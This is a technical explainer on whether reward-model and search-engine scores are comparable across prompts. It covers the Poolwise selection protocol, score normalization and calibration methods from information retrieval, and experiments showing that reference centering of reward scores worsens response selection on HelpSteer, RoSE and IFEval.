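Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's Poolwise protocol tests the decision that a data filter makes. It requires a pool of responses to many prompts, with a score for each response and a label from outside the model, such as a human rating or the result of an automatic check. The tester keeps a fixed share q of the N responses, those with the highest scores, and averages their labels:

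U_q = (1/K) Σ uᵢ, where K = qN, rounded to a whole number

The sum runs over the K responses kept, and uᵢ is the label of response i. Random selection would give the average label of the whole pool, and sorting by the labels themselves gives the highest possible U_q. Poolwise reports ranking within prompts separately, so that good performance on one measure can't hide bad performance on the other.

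A scorer can fall short of the best selection by taking too many responses from the wrong prompts, or by ranking the wrong responses first within a prompt. To separate these errors, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski keep the scorer's ranking within each prompt but use the labels to choose how many of the top-ranked responses to take from each. They call the best result this allows the *prefix oracle*. *Allocation headroom* is the prefix oracle minus U_q, which is the gain from taking the best number of responses from each prompt. *Ordering headroom* is the label-sorted maximum minus the prefix oracle, which is the shortfall that remains even with the best numbers.

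Suppose a pool has three responses to each of two prompts, C and D, and we keep three of the six.

| | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt C, score | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Prompt C, rating | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Prompt D, score | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Prompt D, rating | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The highest scores are 6, 5 and 4, so we keep two responses from C and one from D. Their ratings are 4, 0 and 3, an average of 2.33, only slightly above the pool average of 2.17. Taking one from C and two from D would give ratings of 4, 3 and 2, an average of 3.00. No other division does better, so this is the prefix oracle, and the allocation headroom is 0.67. The three best ratings in the pool are 4, 3 and 3, an average of 3.33, so the ordering headroom is 0.33. Getting those three would require taking C's third-ranked response without its second.

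Now we can add an offset to D's scores and see what changes.

| Added to D's scores | Kept from C | Kept from D | Average rating | Allocation headroom | Ordering headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 2 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The right offset removes all the allocation headroom, and the wrong one makes the selection worse than random. Neither offset changes the ordering headroom or the pairwise accuracy, which stays at five out of six.

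Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's main test used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, with four responses each. One annotator had rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The top 30 percent of responses selected by each of the six reward models had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection and a maximum possible average of 3.73. Allocation headroom was 0.36 to 0.48 points, while ordering headroom was 0.035 to 0.055.

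Comparing prompts badly probably accounts for less of the shortfall than the roughly nine-tenths these numbers imply. The prefix oracle uses the ratings to choose its allocation, and those ratings include a single annotator's random errors, which no real scorer could predict. It can also avoid prompts where the ranking is wrong, as it did in the example by taking only one response from C. Ordering headroom can therefore be this small even though the best of nine scorers ordered only about 76 percent of HelpSteer pairs correctly.

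However, information about prompts does improve selection. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also built predictors that, like the translation sentinel, gave all responses to a prompt the same value. They fitted these on half of the prompts and tested them on the other half, where the selected responses had average ratings of 3.02 to 3.15. Those averages are well above the average for random selection, even though the predictors can't rank responses to the same prompt.

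Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how much a developer loses by choosing a reward model on pairwise accuracy alone. They chose among nine scorers by pairwise accuracy and by selection quality, again using one half of the prompts to choose and the other to test. Choosing by selection quality gained 0.04 points on average. All of this gain came from one of the two halves, since both methods chose the same scorer on the other. The gain also disappeared when they removed the 57 prompts whose four responses all had the same rating. Pairwise accuracy excludes those prompts, just as per-query AUC excludes queries with only one kind of document, but their responses can still be much better or worse than responses to other prompts.

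So there is only weak evidence that choosing an off-the-shelf model by one measure instead of the other leads to a different choice. The evidence is stronger for models that differ only in their training objective. In an experiment covered later, the version with the best pairwise accuracy selected worse responses than another version did.

### How much scores vary between prompts

A developer who has no ratings can instead compute the *between-prompt variance share*, the fraction of the variation in scores that lies between prompts rather than among responses to the same prompt. A share of 0 means prompts don't differ in their average score beyond chance, and a share of 1 means all responses to a prompt have the same score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate the share with an intraclass correlation, which can be slightly negative when the true share is near zero.

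| Dataset | Reward models and AI judges | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.34 to 0.64 (six reward models) | −0.01 |
| HelpSteer | 0.45 to 0.65 (eighteen scorers) | 0.26 |

On HelpSteer2, the reward models score responses to some prompts much higher than responses to others, while people's average ratings are about the same across prompts. The models' prompt-level differences may be arbitrary offsets, but some of the gap could come from the ratings. HelpSteer2's annotators rated responses to the same prompt one after another and might have judged them partly against each other, which would hide differences between prompts. In the training data, the ratings of two responses to the same prompt have a slightly negative correlation (−0.08), which fits this explanation. However, their ratings of the responses' complexity have a share of 0.63, so the annotators could record differences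 between prompts when they noticed them.

Random errors in the ratings also lower the human share, because they add variation within prompts. Correcting for them raises the HelpSteer figure from 0.26 to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable a single annotator is, which could close much of the gap on that dataset. The correction makes almost no difference on HelpSteer2, where the share is already near zero.

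To investigate what causes the models' high shares, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also replaced every prompt with the same instruction and scored the responses again. The six reward models still had shares of 0.44 to 0.59 on HelpSteer2. Much of the clustering therefore doesn't require giving the model the original prompt. Responses to the same prompt tend to share a topic and style, which may be enough to give them similar scores.

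But the original prompt contributes useful information. On HelpSteer, the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating was 0.40 to 0.58 with the original prompts, and only −0.03 to 0.15 with the fixed instruction. The share hardly reflects this difference, because it measures how much scores differ between prompts, not whether prompts with higher human ratings have higher scores.

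The share can't identify the better scorer. Suppose responses to one prompt average a score of 2 and responses to another average 6. Adding an offset to each prompt's scores can swap these averages without changing the share, but a filter will then favor the other prompt. One version of the scorer may select the best responses in the pool and the other the worst.

The share of variance that lies between prompts can also change when the selected responses don't. Suppose one prompt's responses score 0 and 1, and another's score 9 and 10. Then 99 percent of the variance lies between the prompts. An increasing function could turn these scores into 0, 1, 2 and 3, which lowers the share to 80 percent. Any filter would still select the same responses, because the order of all four is unchanged.

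Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared nine scorers on HelpSteer. Neither the scorer with the lowest share nor the one with the highest RewardBench accuracy selected the best responses. Choosing a scorer by either measure gave an average rating 0.04 to 0.09 points below the best scorer's.

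## How search systems adjusted scores after ranking

If an engine's scores aren't comparable, an engineer can sometimes fix this by adjusting the finished scores with a formula, without retraining the ranker. Search researchers developed such formulas for two problems.

In *merging*, several engines answer the same query and a metasearch system combines their lists into one. Scores have to be comparable between engines, but only for that query. In *thresholding*, one engine answers many queries and applies the same cutoff to all of them to select documents. Scores have to be comparable across queries, as they do when a developer filters a pool of responses to different prompts. A formula that works well for merging can make thresholding worse.

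### Merging lists for one query

Two simple formulas put the scores of different engines on a common scale. Min-max normalization maps an engine's lowest score for the query to 0 and its highest to 1:

s′ = (s − min) / (max − min)

The z-score measures how many standard deviations a score lies above or below the average of the engine's list:

s′ = (s − mean) / std

A method called CombSUM then adds up each document's scores from the different engines. In the example below, engines A and B each return four documents for the same query, and a dash means the engine didn't return the document. A missing document counts as 0 after min-max normalization and as −2 after z-score normalization.

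| Document | Engine A | Engine B | Sum of raw scores | Sum after min-max | Sum after z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 0.5 | 20.5 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Q | 16 | 0.8 | 16.8 | 1.42 | 1.08 |
| R | 12 | 0.9 | 12.9 | 1.33 | 0.82 |
| S | 8 | – | 8.0 | 0.00 | −3.34 |
| T | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.25 | −2.63 |

The raw sums give engine A's order, with T at the end, because B's scores are too small to matter. Q moves to the top after either normalization because both engines rank it second.

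Fox and Shaw, in *Combination of Multiple Searches*, tested CombSUM at the second Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation in which research groups run their systems on the same documents and queries. They combined five runs of their own system, two that compared word vectors and three that used a soft form of Boolean matching. Over 50 queries, CombSUM had an average precision of 0.2620, against 0.2250 for the best single run. Average precision is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top, and a perfect ranking scores 1. On another 50 queries, CombSUM beat the best single run 46 times. Combining only two runs usually gave a worse result than the better of the two.

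Fox and Shaw didn't normalize their scores. They weighted words the same way in all five runs, so the scores already covered similar ranges, and they left normalization for future work. A metasearch system combines other people's engines, so it can't make them all weight words the same way.

Montague and Aslam, in *Relevance Score Normalization for Metasearch*, argue that normalized scores should stay the same if an engine's raw scores are all shifted by a constant or multiplied by a positive factor, and that one unusual score shouldn't change the rest very much. Min-max normalization doesn't limit the effect of an unusual score. If a list of 1,000 documents has scores from 8 to 20 and the top score rises to 56, every other document's min-max score falls to a quarter of its previous value. If the list has a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 4.5, the same change increases the standard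 deviation by only about 4 percent, so the other z-scores hardly change.

To test this, Montague and Aslam merged random groups of 2 to 12 systems from three years of TREC, with up to 200 groups of each size. With CombSUM, z-scores almost always gave significantly better results than min-max. On the TREC 5 data, CombSUM with min-max did worse than the best system in the group, while CombSUM with z-scores did better.

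But a normalization has to suit the calculation that follows it, and z-scores work badly with CombMNZ, a variant that multiplies each document's total by the number of engines that returned it. The multiplication is meant to reward documents that several engines found, but about half of all z-scores are negative, and multiplying a negative total pushes a document further down. Adding 2 to every z-score largely fixes the problem.

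Montague and Aslam also tried shifting all the scores so that the lowest was 0, then dividing by their sum, which worked well with both methods. Manmatha and Sever give a theoretical reason why this works. The scores of irrelevant documents roughly follow an exponential distribution, in which higher scores are increasingly rare, and an exponential distribution that starts at 0 depends only on its mean. For lists of equal length, dividing by the sum has the same effect as dividing by the mean. Most documents in a long list are irrelevant, so this gives the irrelevant documents from every engine about the same distribution of scores.

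None of these formulas makes scores comparable across queries. Min-max scaling gives the top document for every query a score of 1, even if the collection contains nothing relevant. Z-scores average 0 for every query, whether the documents are mostly good or mostly bad. Subtracting each prompt's mean from its reward scores can likewise erase the difference between a prompt with mostly good responses and one with mostly bad responses.

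### Learning a mapping from shared documents

Min-max and z-scores can fail even within one query if the engines search different collections. If a medical library and a sports archive both answer a query about knee surgery, min-max gives the top document from each a score of 1, although the library's document is probably much better.

In a method called semi-supervised learning (SSL), the merging system collects a sample of documents from each engine in advance and builds a small central index with its own scoring formula. When a query arrives, some of the documents an engine returns are also in the sample, so they have both an engine score and a central score. The merging system fits a line through these pairs of scores and uses it to convert the engine's other scores to the central scale.

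Imagine that the library's engine gives two sampled documents 20 and 10, while the central formula gives them 0.50 and 0.30. The line through these points is

central score = 0.02 × engine score + 0.10

so a document the library scores at 16 gets 0.42. The archive gives two other sampled documents 0.9 and 0.5, and their central scores are 0.35 and 0.15. Its line has a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of −0.10, so a document it scores at 0.95 gets 0.375 and ranks below the library's. Min-max could not have produced this result reliably, because neither engine's list contains any information about the other collection.

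Fitting the line requires enough shared documents. The Lemur Project's search toolkit falls back on an older formula, CORI, when it has too little training data for regression merging. The converted scores also depend on the central formula. *Mixture model with multiple centralized retrieval algorithms for result merging* criticizes SSL for choosing a single central formula arbitrarily, which is a problem when the engines differ widely. The shared documents put all the scores on one scale, but they don't ensure that the scale measures relevance well.

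### Estimating relevance from the shape of the scores

Some users need to know which documents to read first and where to stop reading. *A Signal-to-Noise Approach to Score Normalization* gives the examples of legal and patent search, where a ranked list has no obvious cutoff. If an engine could turn each score into a probability of relevance, the same cutoff would mean the same thing for every query.

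Manmatha, Rath and Feng (2001), in *Modeling Score Distributions for Combining the Outputs of Search Engines*, estimate this probability without any relevance labels for the query. When they examined TREC queries for which they did have labels, they found that the scores of relevant documents usually fit a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, while the scores of irrelevant documents fit an exponential. For a new query, they assume that the scores are a mixture of the two. If π is the share of relevant documents, the density of scores is

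p(s) = π N(s; μ, σ²) + (1 − π) λ exp(−λs)

where N is the normal density with mean μ and variance σ², and 1/λ is the mean of the exponential.

To fit the mixture, they start with rough guesses for the two curves and calculate the probability that each document belongs to the normal one. They then re-estimate both curves with these probabilities as weights, and repeat the two steps until the estimates settle. This procedure is known as expectation maximization. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a document with score s is relevant:

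P(rel | s) = π N(s; μ, σ²) / p(s)

The engine fits the curves separately for each query, so the same score can lead to different probabilities. The next table assumes relevant documents have a mean score of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and irrelevant ones have a mean of 0.1. The two queries differ only in how many of the returned documents are relevant.

| Score | Probability if 10% are relevant | Probability if 1% are relevant |
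|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

A document that scores 0.5 probably belongs in the results for the first query but not for the second. The share π serves as the prior odds that Robertson and Zaragoza dropped when they derived BM25. The model estimates π from the distribution of scores alone.

The last row of the table shows a fault in the model. A document that scores 0.9 should be more likely to be relevant than one that scores 0.6, but its estimated probability is much lower. The normal curve falls faster than the exponential, so at very high scores the exponential is always larger, and the model gives the document a low probability of relevance. The probability starts to fall at μ + λσ², which is 0.6 in this example.

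Manmatha and colleagues noticed that the estimated probability of relevance peaks and then falls as scores rise, so they replaced the curve beyond its peak with a straight line that rises to a probability of 1 at a score of 1. They also tried a gamma distribution for relevant documents because it falls more slowly than a normal distribution, but when they fitted the mixture without labels, the gamma turned into a second exponential.

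The patch has no theoretical justification, though the damage is usually limited to the top few documents. The fitted curves are at fault, not the engine's ranking. If the falling probabilities were right, reversing the order of the top documents would improve the results, but on TREC rankings it makes them worse.

The lack of relevant documents is a more serious practical problem. Manmatha and colleagues usually needed more than 60 for a good fit to the normal distribution, and many queries have far fewer. If a query has none, the procedure may still fit a normal curve to some of the irrelevant documents and give them high probabilities of relevance.

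In metasearch, the model performed about as well as the simpler formulas. Manmatha and colleagues averaged the estimated probabilities from two engines, INQUERY and SMART, on 50 queries. The merged list had about 6 percent higher average precision than INQUERY's and 13 percent higher than SMART's. CombMNZ with min-max scores did about 1 percent better than the averaged probabilities, but the difference was not significant. When relevance labels were used to help fit the curves, the gain over INQUERY rose to about 10 percent, so errors in the unlabeled fit had removed a substantial part of the possible improvement.

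These results concern merging. They are only indirect evidence that one probability threshold would work across queries, because average precision is calculated within each query and doesn't depend on whether probabilities are comparable between queries.

### Comparing topics against irrelevant documents

Topic Detection and Tracking, a US research program of the late 1990s and early 2000s, included a tracking task in which a system received a few news stories about an event and had to decide whether each new story was about the same event. Evaluators counted missed stories and false alarms over many topics, so a system that used one threshold for all topics needed scores that were comparable across topics.

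A common solution was to score a set of stories known to be off topic and use them as a reference:

s′ = (s − mean of off-topic scores) / (standard deviation of off-topic scores)

This looks like the z-score used in merging, but the mean and standard deviation come from separate stories rather than from the candidates. Off-topic stories are also easy to find, whereas a new topic has few known relevant stories.

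For example, stories about an election share many words with other political news, so off-topic stories might score 0.30 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. For a volcanic eruption, off-topic stories might average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.02. A new story that scores 0.35 for the election is 1 standard deviation above the off-topic average, while one that scores 0.15 for the eruption is 5 above. A raw threshold of 0.25 would accept the first story and reject the second, but a normalized threshold of 3 would do the opposite.

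If none of the candidates is about the eruption, their normalized scores will probably all be low, so the system can reject every one. If the z-scores were computed from the candidates themselves, some would score above average even though none was relevant. But the reference stories only make the scores of irrelevant stories comparable across topics. Relevant stories may average 5 standard deviations above the reference for one topic and 10 for another, and a threshold of 7 would then miss most of the relevant stories for the first topic.

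### Predicting which queries have good results

*Query performance prediction* estimates how good a query's results are without relevance labels. Many predictors use the spread of the top scores. A few documents that score far above the rest probably match the query especially well, while nearly equal top scores give little basis for ranking one document above another.

The spread isn't directly comparable across queries, because some queries stretch all their scores. A well-known predictor called normalized query commitment therefore divides the standard deviation of the top scores by the size of the score that the whole collection would get if it were one long document:

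NQC(q) = std(top k scores) / |score of the collection|

If the top scores for two queries both have a standard deviation of 1.6, but the collection's score is 4 for the first query and 16 for the second, the predictor gives 0.40 and 0.10. It divides the standard deviation by the collection's score, so the first query rates higher because its top scores vary more relative to that score.

Adding a constant to the top scores doesn't change their standard deviation, so the spread can provide information about a query even when the scores have an arbitrary offset. However, a narrow spread can mean that the top documents are equally bad or that they are equally good, as they often are when a query is easy and the collection has many relevant documents.

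Manmatha and colleagues used a related idea to decide which engines to trust. They paired INQUERY with a much weaker engine from Xerox, whose average precision was less than half of INQUERY's. Averaging the two engines' probabilities gave worse results than using INQUERY alone. They then ignored an engine for any query where its highest estimated probability of relevance was below 0.7, unless both engines fell short. This improved the merged results, but they were still worse than INQUERY's. The shape of the scores contained some information about quality, but not enough to identify the better engine reliably.

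### Fitting one curve to relevance labels

With labels for some past results, an engineer can fit a curve that converts scores into probabilities directly. *Platt scaling* uses a sigmoid curve with two adjustable numbers:

P(rel | s) = σ(as + b)

The engineer chooses a and b to minimize log loss on labeled documents that the ranker didn't see in training. If a is positive, higher scores always get higher probabilities.

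*Isotonic regression* finds the probabilities with the smallest squared error against the labels, requiring only that they never fall as the score rises. A simple way to compute them is to sort the documents by score, start with each label as its own estimate, and average neighboring estimates whenever the document with the higher score has the lower estimate.

The table shows both methods on six documents. The third and fourth documents have labels in the wrong order, so isotonic regression averages the two labels.

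| Score | Label | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |

Isotonic regression follows the data closely, which helps with millions of labels but not with six. Here it assigns four documents a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Platt scaling gives more cautious estimates, but it can only fit a sigmoid-shaped relationship.

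*Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on Avazu, a public dataset of about 40 million records of ads and whether users clicked on them. Both methods made the predicted click rates much more accurate but didn't improve the order of the ads. Platt scaling reduced the expected calibration error from 0.0413 to 0.0109, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.0088, while the AUC over all records stayed at 0.7413 with both.

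This is a mathematical necessity. Take a pool of documents for any mixture of queries, and keep the K documents with the highest scores. Let f be any strictly increasing function, which means that

f(s) > f(t) exactly when s > t

The filter keeps the K documents with the highest scores. Applying f to every score doesn't change the documents' order, so the filter keeps the same K documents. Tied scores remain tied, so any fixed rule for breaking ties also gives the same result.

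Platt scaling is strictly increasing when *a* is positive, so it can't change what this kind of filter keeps. Isotonic regression can't put a lower-scoring document ahead of a higher-scoring one, but it can turn different scores into ties, as it did with 3 and 4 in the table, and the tie-breaking rule may then affect the selection.

A single curve can still help an engineer choose a threshold. If the engineer wants to accept documents with at least an even chance of relevance, the curve shows which raw score corresponds to a probability of 0.5. This threshold may change how many documents the engine accepts, but the engine always takes them from the top of the same list.

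### Adding information about the query

Calibration can change the order of documents across queries only if it assigns different probabilities to equal scores from different queries. In the earlier BM25 example, two documents had the same score, but one had a 2 percent chance of relevance and the other had a 67 percent chance, because the prior odds for their queries were 1 to 1,000 and 1 to 10. A curve that uses only the score must give both documents the same probability.

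One solution is to add a term for the query to Platt scaling:

P(rel | s, q) = σ(as + b + w · z(q))

Here z(q) is a list of numbers that describe the query, such as its length and how rare its words are, and w holds a learned weight for each. If the score is the natural logarithm of the factor of 20 in that example (about 3.0), with a = 1 and b = 0, the ideal query terms are the logarithms of the prior odds, −6.9 and −2.3. Adding the score gives −3.9 and 0.7, which the sigmoid function converts to probabilities of 2 and 67 percent. In practice, the result depends on how well the chosen features predict the missing odds for new queries.

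LinkedIn's search engine for jobs and people uses a more elaborate version, which Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues describe in *Semantic Search At LinkedIn*. A small language model scores the top 250 candidate results for a query, and a separate calibration layer converts the scores into probabilities. The layer resembles isotonic regression, but it also takes features and context as input. For each result, it predicts an overall probability and 25 others, one for each position where the result could appear on the page.

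Adding the position raised the AUC for predicting clicks on job results from 0.6704 to 0.7095. Users click more on results near the top, so knowing where a result appeared improves click predictions without adding any information about its relevance. Borisyuk and colleagues interpret the gain as a sign of this bias. It doesn't mean that the search results became better. The separate predictions help decide which result to place in each position, particularly in auctions, where the expected number of clicks affects the price.

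The Avazu results show more clearly what features add. Bai, Zhang and colleagues also measured calibration error separately for each website where the ads appeared. Isotonic regression reduced this per-site error only from 0.4207 to 0.2313, although it removed almost four-fifths of the overall error. Predictions for many sites were still consistently too high or too low, and one curve for all sites could not correct them.

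Their own method, unconstrained monotonic calibration, learns a different curve for each combination of features. A neural network h takes a possible score t and the features z, and its output is always positive. The method treats this output as the slope of a curve and adds up the slopes to find the curve's height:

U(s, z) = ∫ h(t, z) dt + β

The integral runs from 0 to the log-odds of the original prediction s, and β is a constant. Since the slope is always positive, the curve always rises, but it can otherwise have almost any smooth shape. The final prediction is

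s′ = σ(exp(w(z)) U(s, z) + b(z))

where w(z) and b(z) are further outputs learned from the features. The factor exp(w(z)) is always positive and changes the scale, while b(z) adds an offset. For two ads with the same features, the one with the higher original prediction always keeps the higher calibrated prediction. Ads with different features can change places.

This method reduced the overall calibration error to 0.0033 and the error by website to 0.1172, and raised the AUC from 0.7413 to 0.7521. When Bai, Zhang and colleagues removed the features from the curve, the AUC returned to 0.7413. Three earlier neural calibrators that also used features had AUCs of 0.7514 to 0.7516, so nearly all the improvement in ranking came from using features rather than from the more flexible curve.

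They also tried the method in video search at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with more than 400 million daily users. In a week-long experiment, it increased total watch time by 0.414 percent and the click-through rate by 0.170 percent compared with a smoothed version of isotonic regression. Kuaishou combines predictions of several user actions into one ranking score, so even a calibration curve that uses no features can change the order of the videos by changing how much one prediction counts relative to the others.

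On Avazu, the grouped AUC also rose, from 0.6544 to 0.6654, which means the calibrator changed the order within groups as well as between them. It could do this because some of its features described individual ads. A calibrator with such features can improve a ranking, but it can also damage a good one.

An engineer who trusts the order within each query can avoid this by giving the calibrator only information about the query besides the score. All the documents for one query then pass through the same rising curve, so only the order between queries can change. But the training labels have to be comparable across queries. If each label only records which of two documents for the same query is better, the query term cancels in a Bradley-Terry model, as any shared offset does, and no number of these comparisons can determine w.

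## Adjusting reward scores after training

In topic tracking, researchers made scores comparable by subtracting the average score of stories they knew were off topic. A developer with a finished reward model can similarly sample extra responses to each prompt, score them, and use those scores as a reference.

Off-topic stories are equally irrelevant to every topic, so any difference in their average score between two topics must come from the scoring scale. Reference responses, however, differ in quality from prompt to prompt, because a language model answers easy prompts better than hard ones. Subtracting their average score therefore removes real differences in answer quality along with the prompt offset, which may be arbitrary.

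### Four adjustments

*Reference centering* subtracts the average score of k reference responses z₁, …, zₖ to the same prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − b(x), where b(x) = (1/k) Σ r(x, zᵢ)

Dividing the result by the standard deviation of the reference scores also removes a prompt-specific scale.

With few references, b(x) is a noisy estimate. *Shrinkage* pulls it towards b̄, the average of b(x) over all prompts:

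b′(x) = b̄ + B (b(x) − b̄), where B = τ² / (τ² + s²/k)

Here τ² is the variance of true average scores across prompts, and s² is the variance of scores within a prompt. As the number of references grows, B approaches 1 and shrinkage becomes ordinary centering.

The fourth method replaces each score with its percentile, the share of reference responses that it beats.

Suppose the references for prompt E score 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and those for prompt F score 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. The table shows two new responses to each prompt, with human ratings from 0 to 4.

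| Response | Rating | Raw score | Centered | Centered and divided | Shrinkage, B = 0.5 | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, first | 4 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.06 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| E, second | 3 | 5.5 | −0.5 | −0.35 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| F, first | 2 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.70 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| F, second | 1 | 1.2 | −0.8 | −1.13 | −1.8 | 0.2 |

No adjustment changes the order of responses within a prompt. If we keep the two highest-scoring of the four responses, we keep both responses to E under the raw scores and the shrinkage version, and their average rating is 3.5. Under the other three methods, we keep one response from each prompt, and the average rating is 3.0.

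If the ratings are swapped, so that F's responses are rated 4 and 3 and E's are rated 2 and 1, selecting by raw score still picks both responses to E, but their average rating is now 1.5. Selecting by centered score still gives an average of 3.0. Centering removes score differences between prompts, which helps when those differences are misleading but loses useful information when they are accurate.

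After centering, a score measures how much better a response is than the reference model's usual answer to that prompt. If the reference model writes good code and bad poems, an average poem will score higher than an average program.

None of these adjustments fixes faults in how the reward model scores individual responses, such as a preference for long answers. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to correct that preference after training.

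### Reference centering on HelpSteer

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested reference centering on the same 378 HelpSteer prompts as before. They sampled twelve references per prompt, half from Qwen3-1.7B and half from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, both small open language models. They then used each of the six reward models to select the top 30 percent of the pool, or 454 responses, once by raw score and once by centered score.

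| Reward model | Trained on | Average rating, raw | Change after centering | Share replaced | Rating of responses added | Rating of responses dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B | pairs | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | pairs | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 |
| Tulu 3 8B | pairs | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 |
| ArmoRM 8B | ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 |
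| URM 8B | ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 |
| DPA Mistral 7B | ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 |

Centering lowered the average rating of the selected responses for every model, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale, and all six 95 percent confidence intervals for the change lie below zero. The change equals the share of responses replaced times the difference in average rating between the added and dropped responses. For the first model, that is 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33. Centering removed about three-quarters of this model's advantage over random selection, which averages 2.83, and about one-seventh of DPA's.

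Centering preserves the order of responses within each prompt, so a test of within-prompt ranking would not have detected any of this. The damage came from selecting responses from a different mix of prompts. Depending on the model, centering selected 29 to 102 fewer responses from the third of prompts with the best-rated answers and 28 to 91 more from the third with the worst-rated answers.

Centering generally hurt the models trained on pairs more than the models trained on ratings, even though pairwise training leaves the offset free and so might seem to give those models the most to gain. The six models also differ in their training data and underlying language models, so this doesn't show that pairwise training causes a larger loss.

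Centering lowered the average rating at every level tested, from keeping 10 percent to keeping 70 percent, not just at 30 percent. For five of the six models, the drop was largest at 10 percent, the strictest filter.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried to improve the baseline and found that noise explains some of the loss. When they centered each response on just one of the other rated responses to the same prompt, the selected responses lost 0.19 to 0.30 points. Using all three others reduced the loss to between 0.14 and 0.21 points, and extrapolating to an unlimited number still gives a loss of 0.10 to 0.17.

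Shrinkage hardly helped, with losses of 0.04 to 0.31 points. Twelve references are enough to estimate a prompt's average score quite precisely, so B was 0.96 to 0.98 and the method was almost the same as full centering. Shrinkage accounts for noise in the average, but not for any useful information the average may contain.

A more direct approach is to subtract only a fraction λ of the reference average and use ratings to choose λ. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose λ on one half of the prompts and applied it to the other, then swapped the halves. The best value was 0, meaning no centering, every time except for one half with Tulu 3, where it was 0.1.

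The choice of reference model also mattered. Six references from Qwen3-1.7B gave losses of 0.11 to 0.36, while six from another small model, Phi-3.5-mini, gave losses of 0.02 to 0.26. No set of references improved on the raw scores.

### Other tasks and scorers

Two further datasets gave similar results. The test on RoSE, a dataset of news summaries, used 500 articles, each summarized by eight systems. Each summary's label is the share of facts from a reference summary that it includes. Centering lowered the average label of the selected summaries for five of the six reward models, by 0.007 to 0.052, and four of those drops were clearly different from zero. For the sixth model, ArmoRM, the average rose by 0.003, which could easily be chance.

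IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated six responses to each prompt and selected the top 30 percent of the pool. With centering, the share of selected responses that followed all their instructions was 6 to 11 percentage points lower, and the loss was clear for all six models.

IFEval also shows why prompt-level information can be so valuable. All six responses passed the check for 218 prompts, and all six failed for 54. For these prompts, half of the total, the choice among responses doesn't matter, but whether the filter takes any of them matters a great deal. The references came from the same two language models as the candidates, so centering brings the scores for easy and hard prompts to about the same level.

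Centering also hurt scorers that should have a more meaningful scale. It lowered the result for WildReward, which was trained on users' reactions, by 0.17 points on HelpSteer. Two commercial language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, judged each response ten times with a one-digit rating. Selecting responses by their average rating gave mean human ratings of 3.23 and 3.26, and centering lowered these by 0.10 and 0.22. Nobody trained these judges on HelpSteer pairs for this experiment. They rated each response by itself, so their scores didn't have the arbitrary offset that a pairwise loss allows, and centering removed information from them too.

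Centering looks more promising for comparing language models that answered different prompts, because it should cancel the advantage of getting easy ones. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on the twenty trials in which five models answered different mixes of prompts. They checked whether centering brought the ranking by average reward closer to the ranking by a large AI judge that compared the models on all the prompts. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) rose by at most 0.10, and no increase was clearly different from zero. With only five models, though, a real improvement would be hard to detect.

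The loss in selected quality also hasn't been observed in a trained model. The fine-tuning experiment described earlier compared raw and centered scores and found no detectable difference between the resulting models.

### Why the raw averages were useful

The loss probably occurred because centering removed each prompt's average raw score, which partly tracked quality. Pairwise training does not constrain these averages, but on HelpSteer they still had a correlation of 0.40 to 0.58 with the prompts' average human ratings.

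Part of that correlation comes from the particular responses in the dataset. If a prompt happens to have four unusually good responses, its average score and average rating will both be high. To reduce this effect, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared the average score of one half of each prompt's responses with the average rating of the other half. The correlation fell to between 0.22 and 0.31. The human ratings of the two halves correlated at only 0.38, so the models captured a modest but real part of the difference between prompts.

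If this explanation is right, centering should do less harm where human ratings hardly vary between prompts, as in HelpSteer2. Each prompt in that dataset has two responses, so Modrzejewski and Radzikowski adjusted each response's score by subtracting the score of the other. This raised the overall rank correlation with human ratings for four of the six reward models, whereas a similar adjustment on HelpSteer lowered it for all six. But the average rating of the selected responses on HelpSteer2 still fell by 0.01 to 0.24 points.

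Full centering and raw scores are two extremes of a more general formula, which a developer can fit to ratings:

predicted rating = a + b₁ (r(x, y) − b(x)) + b₂ b(x)

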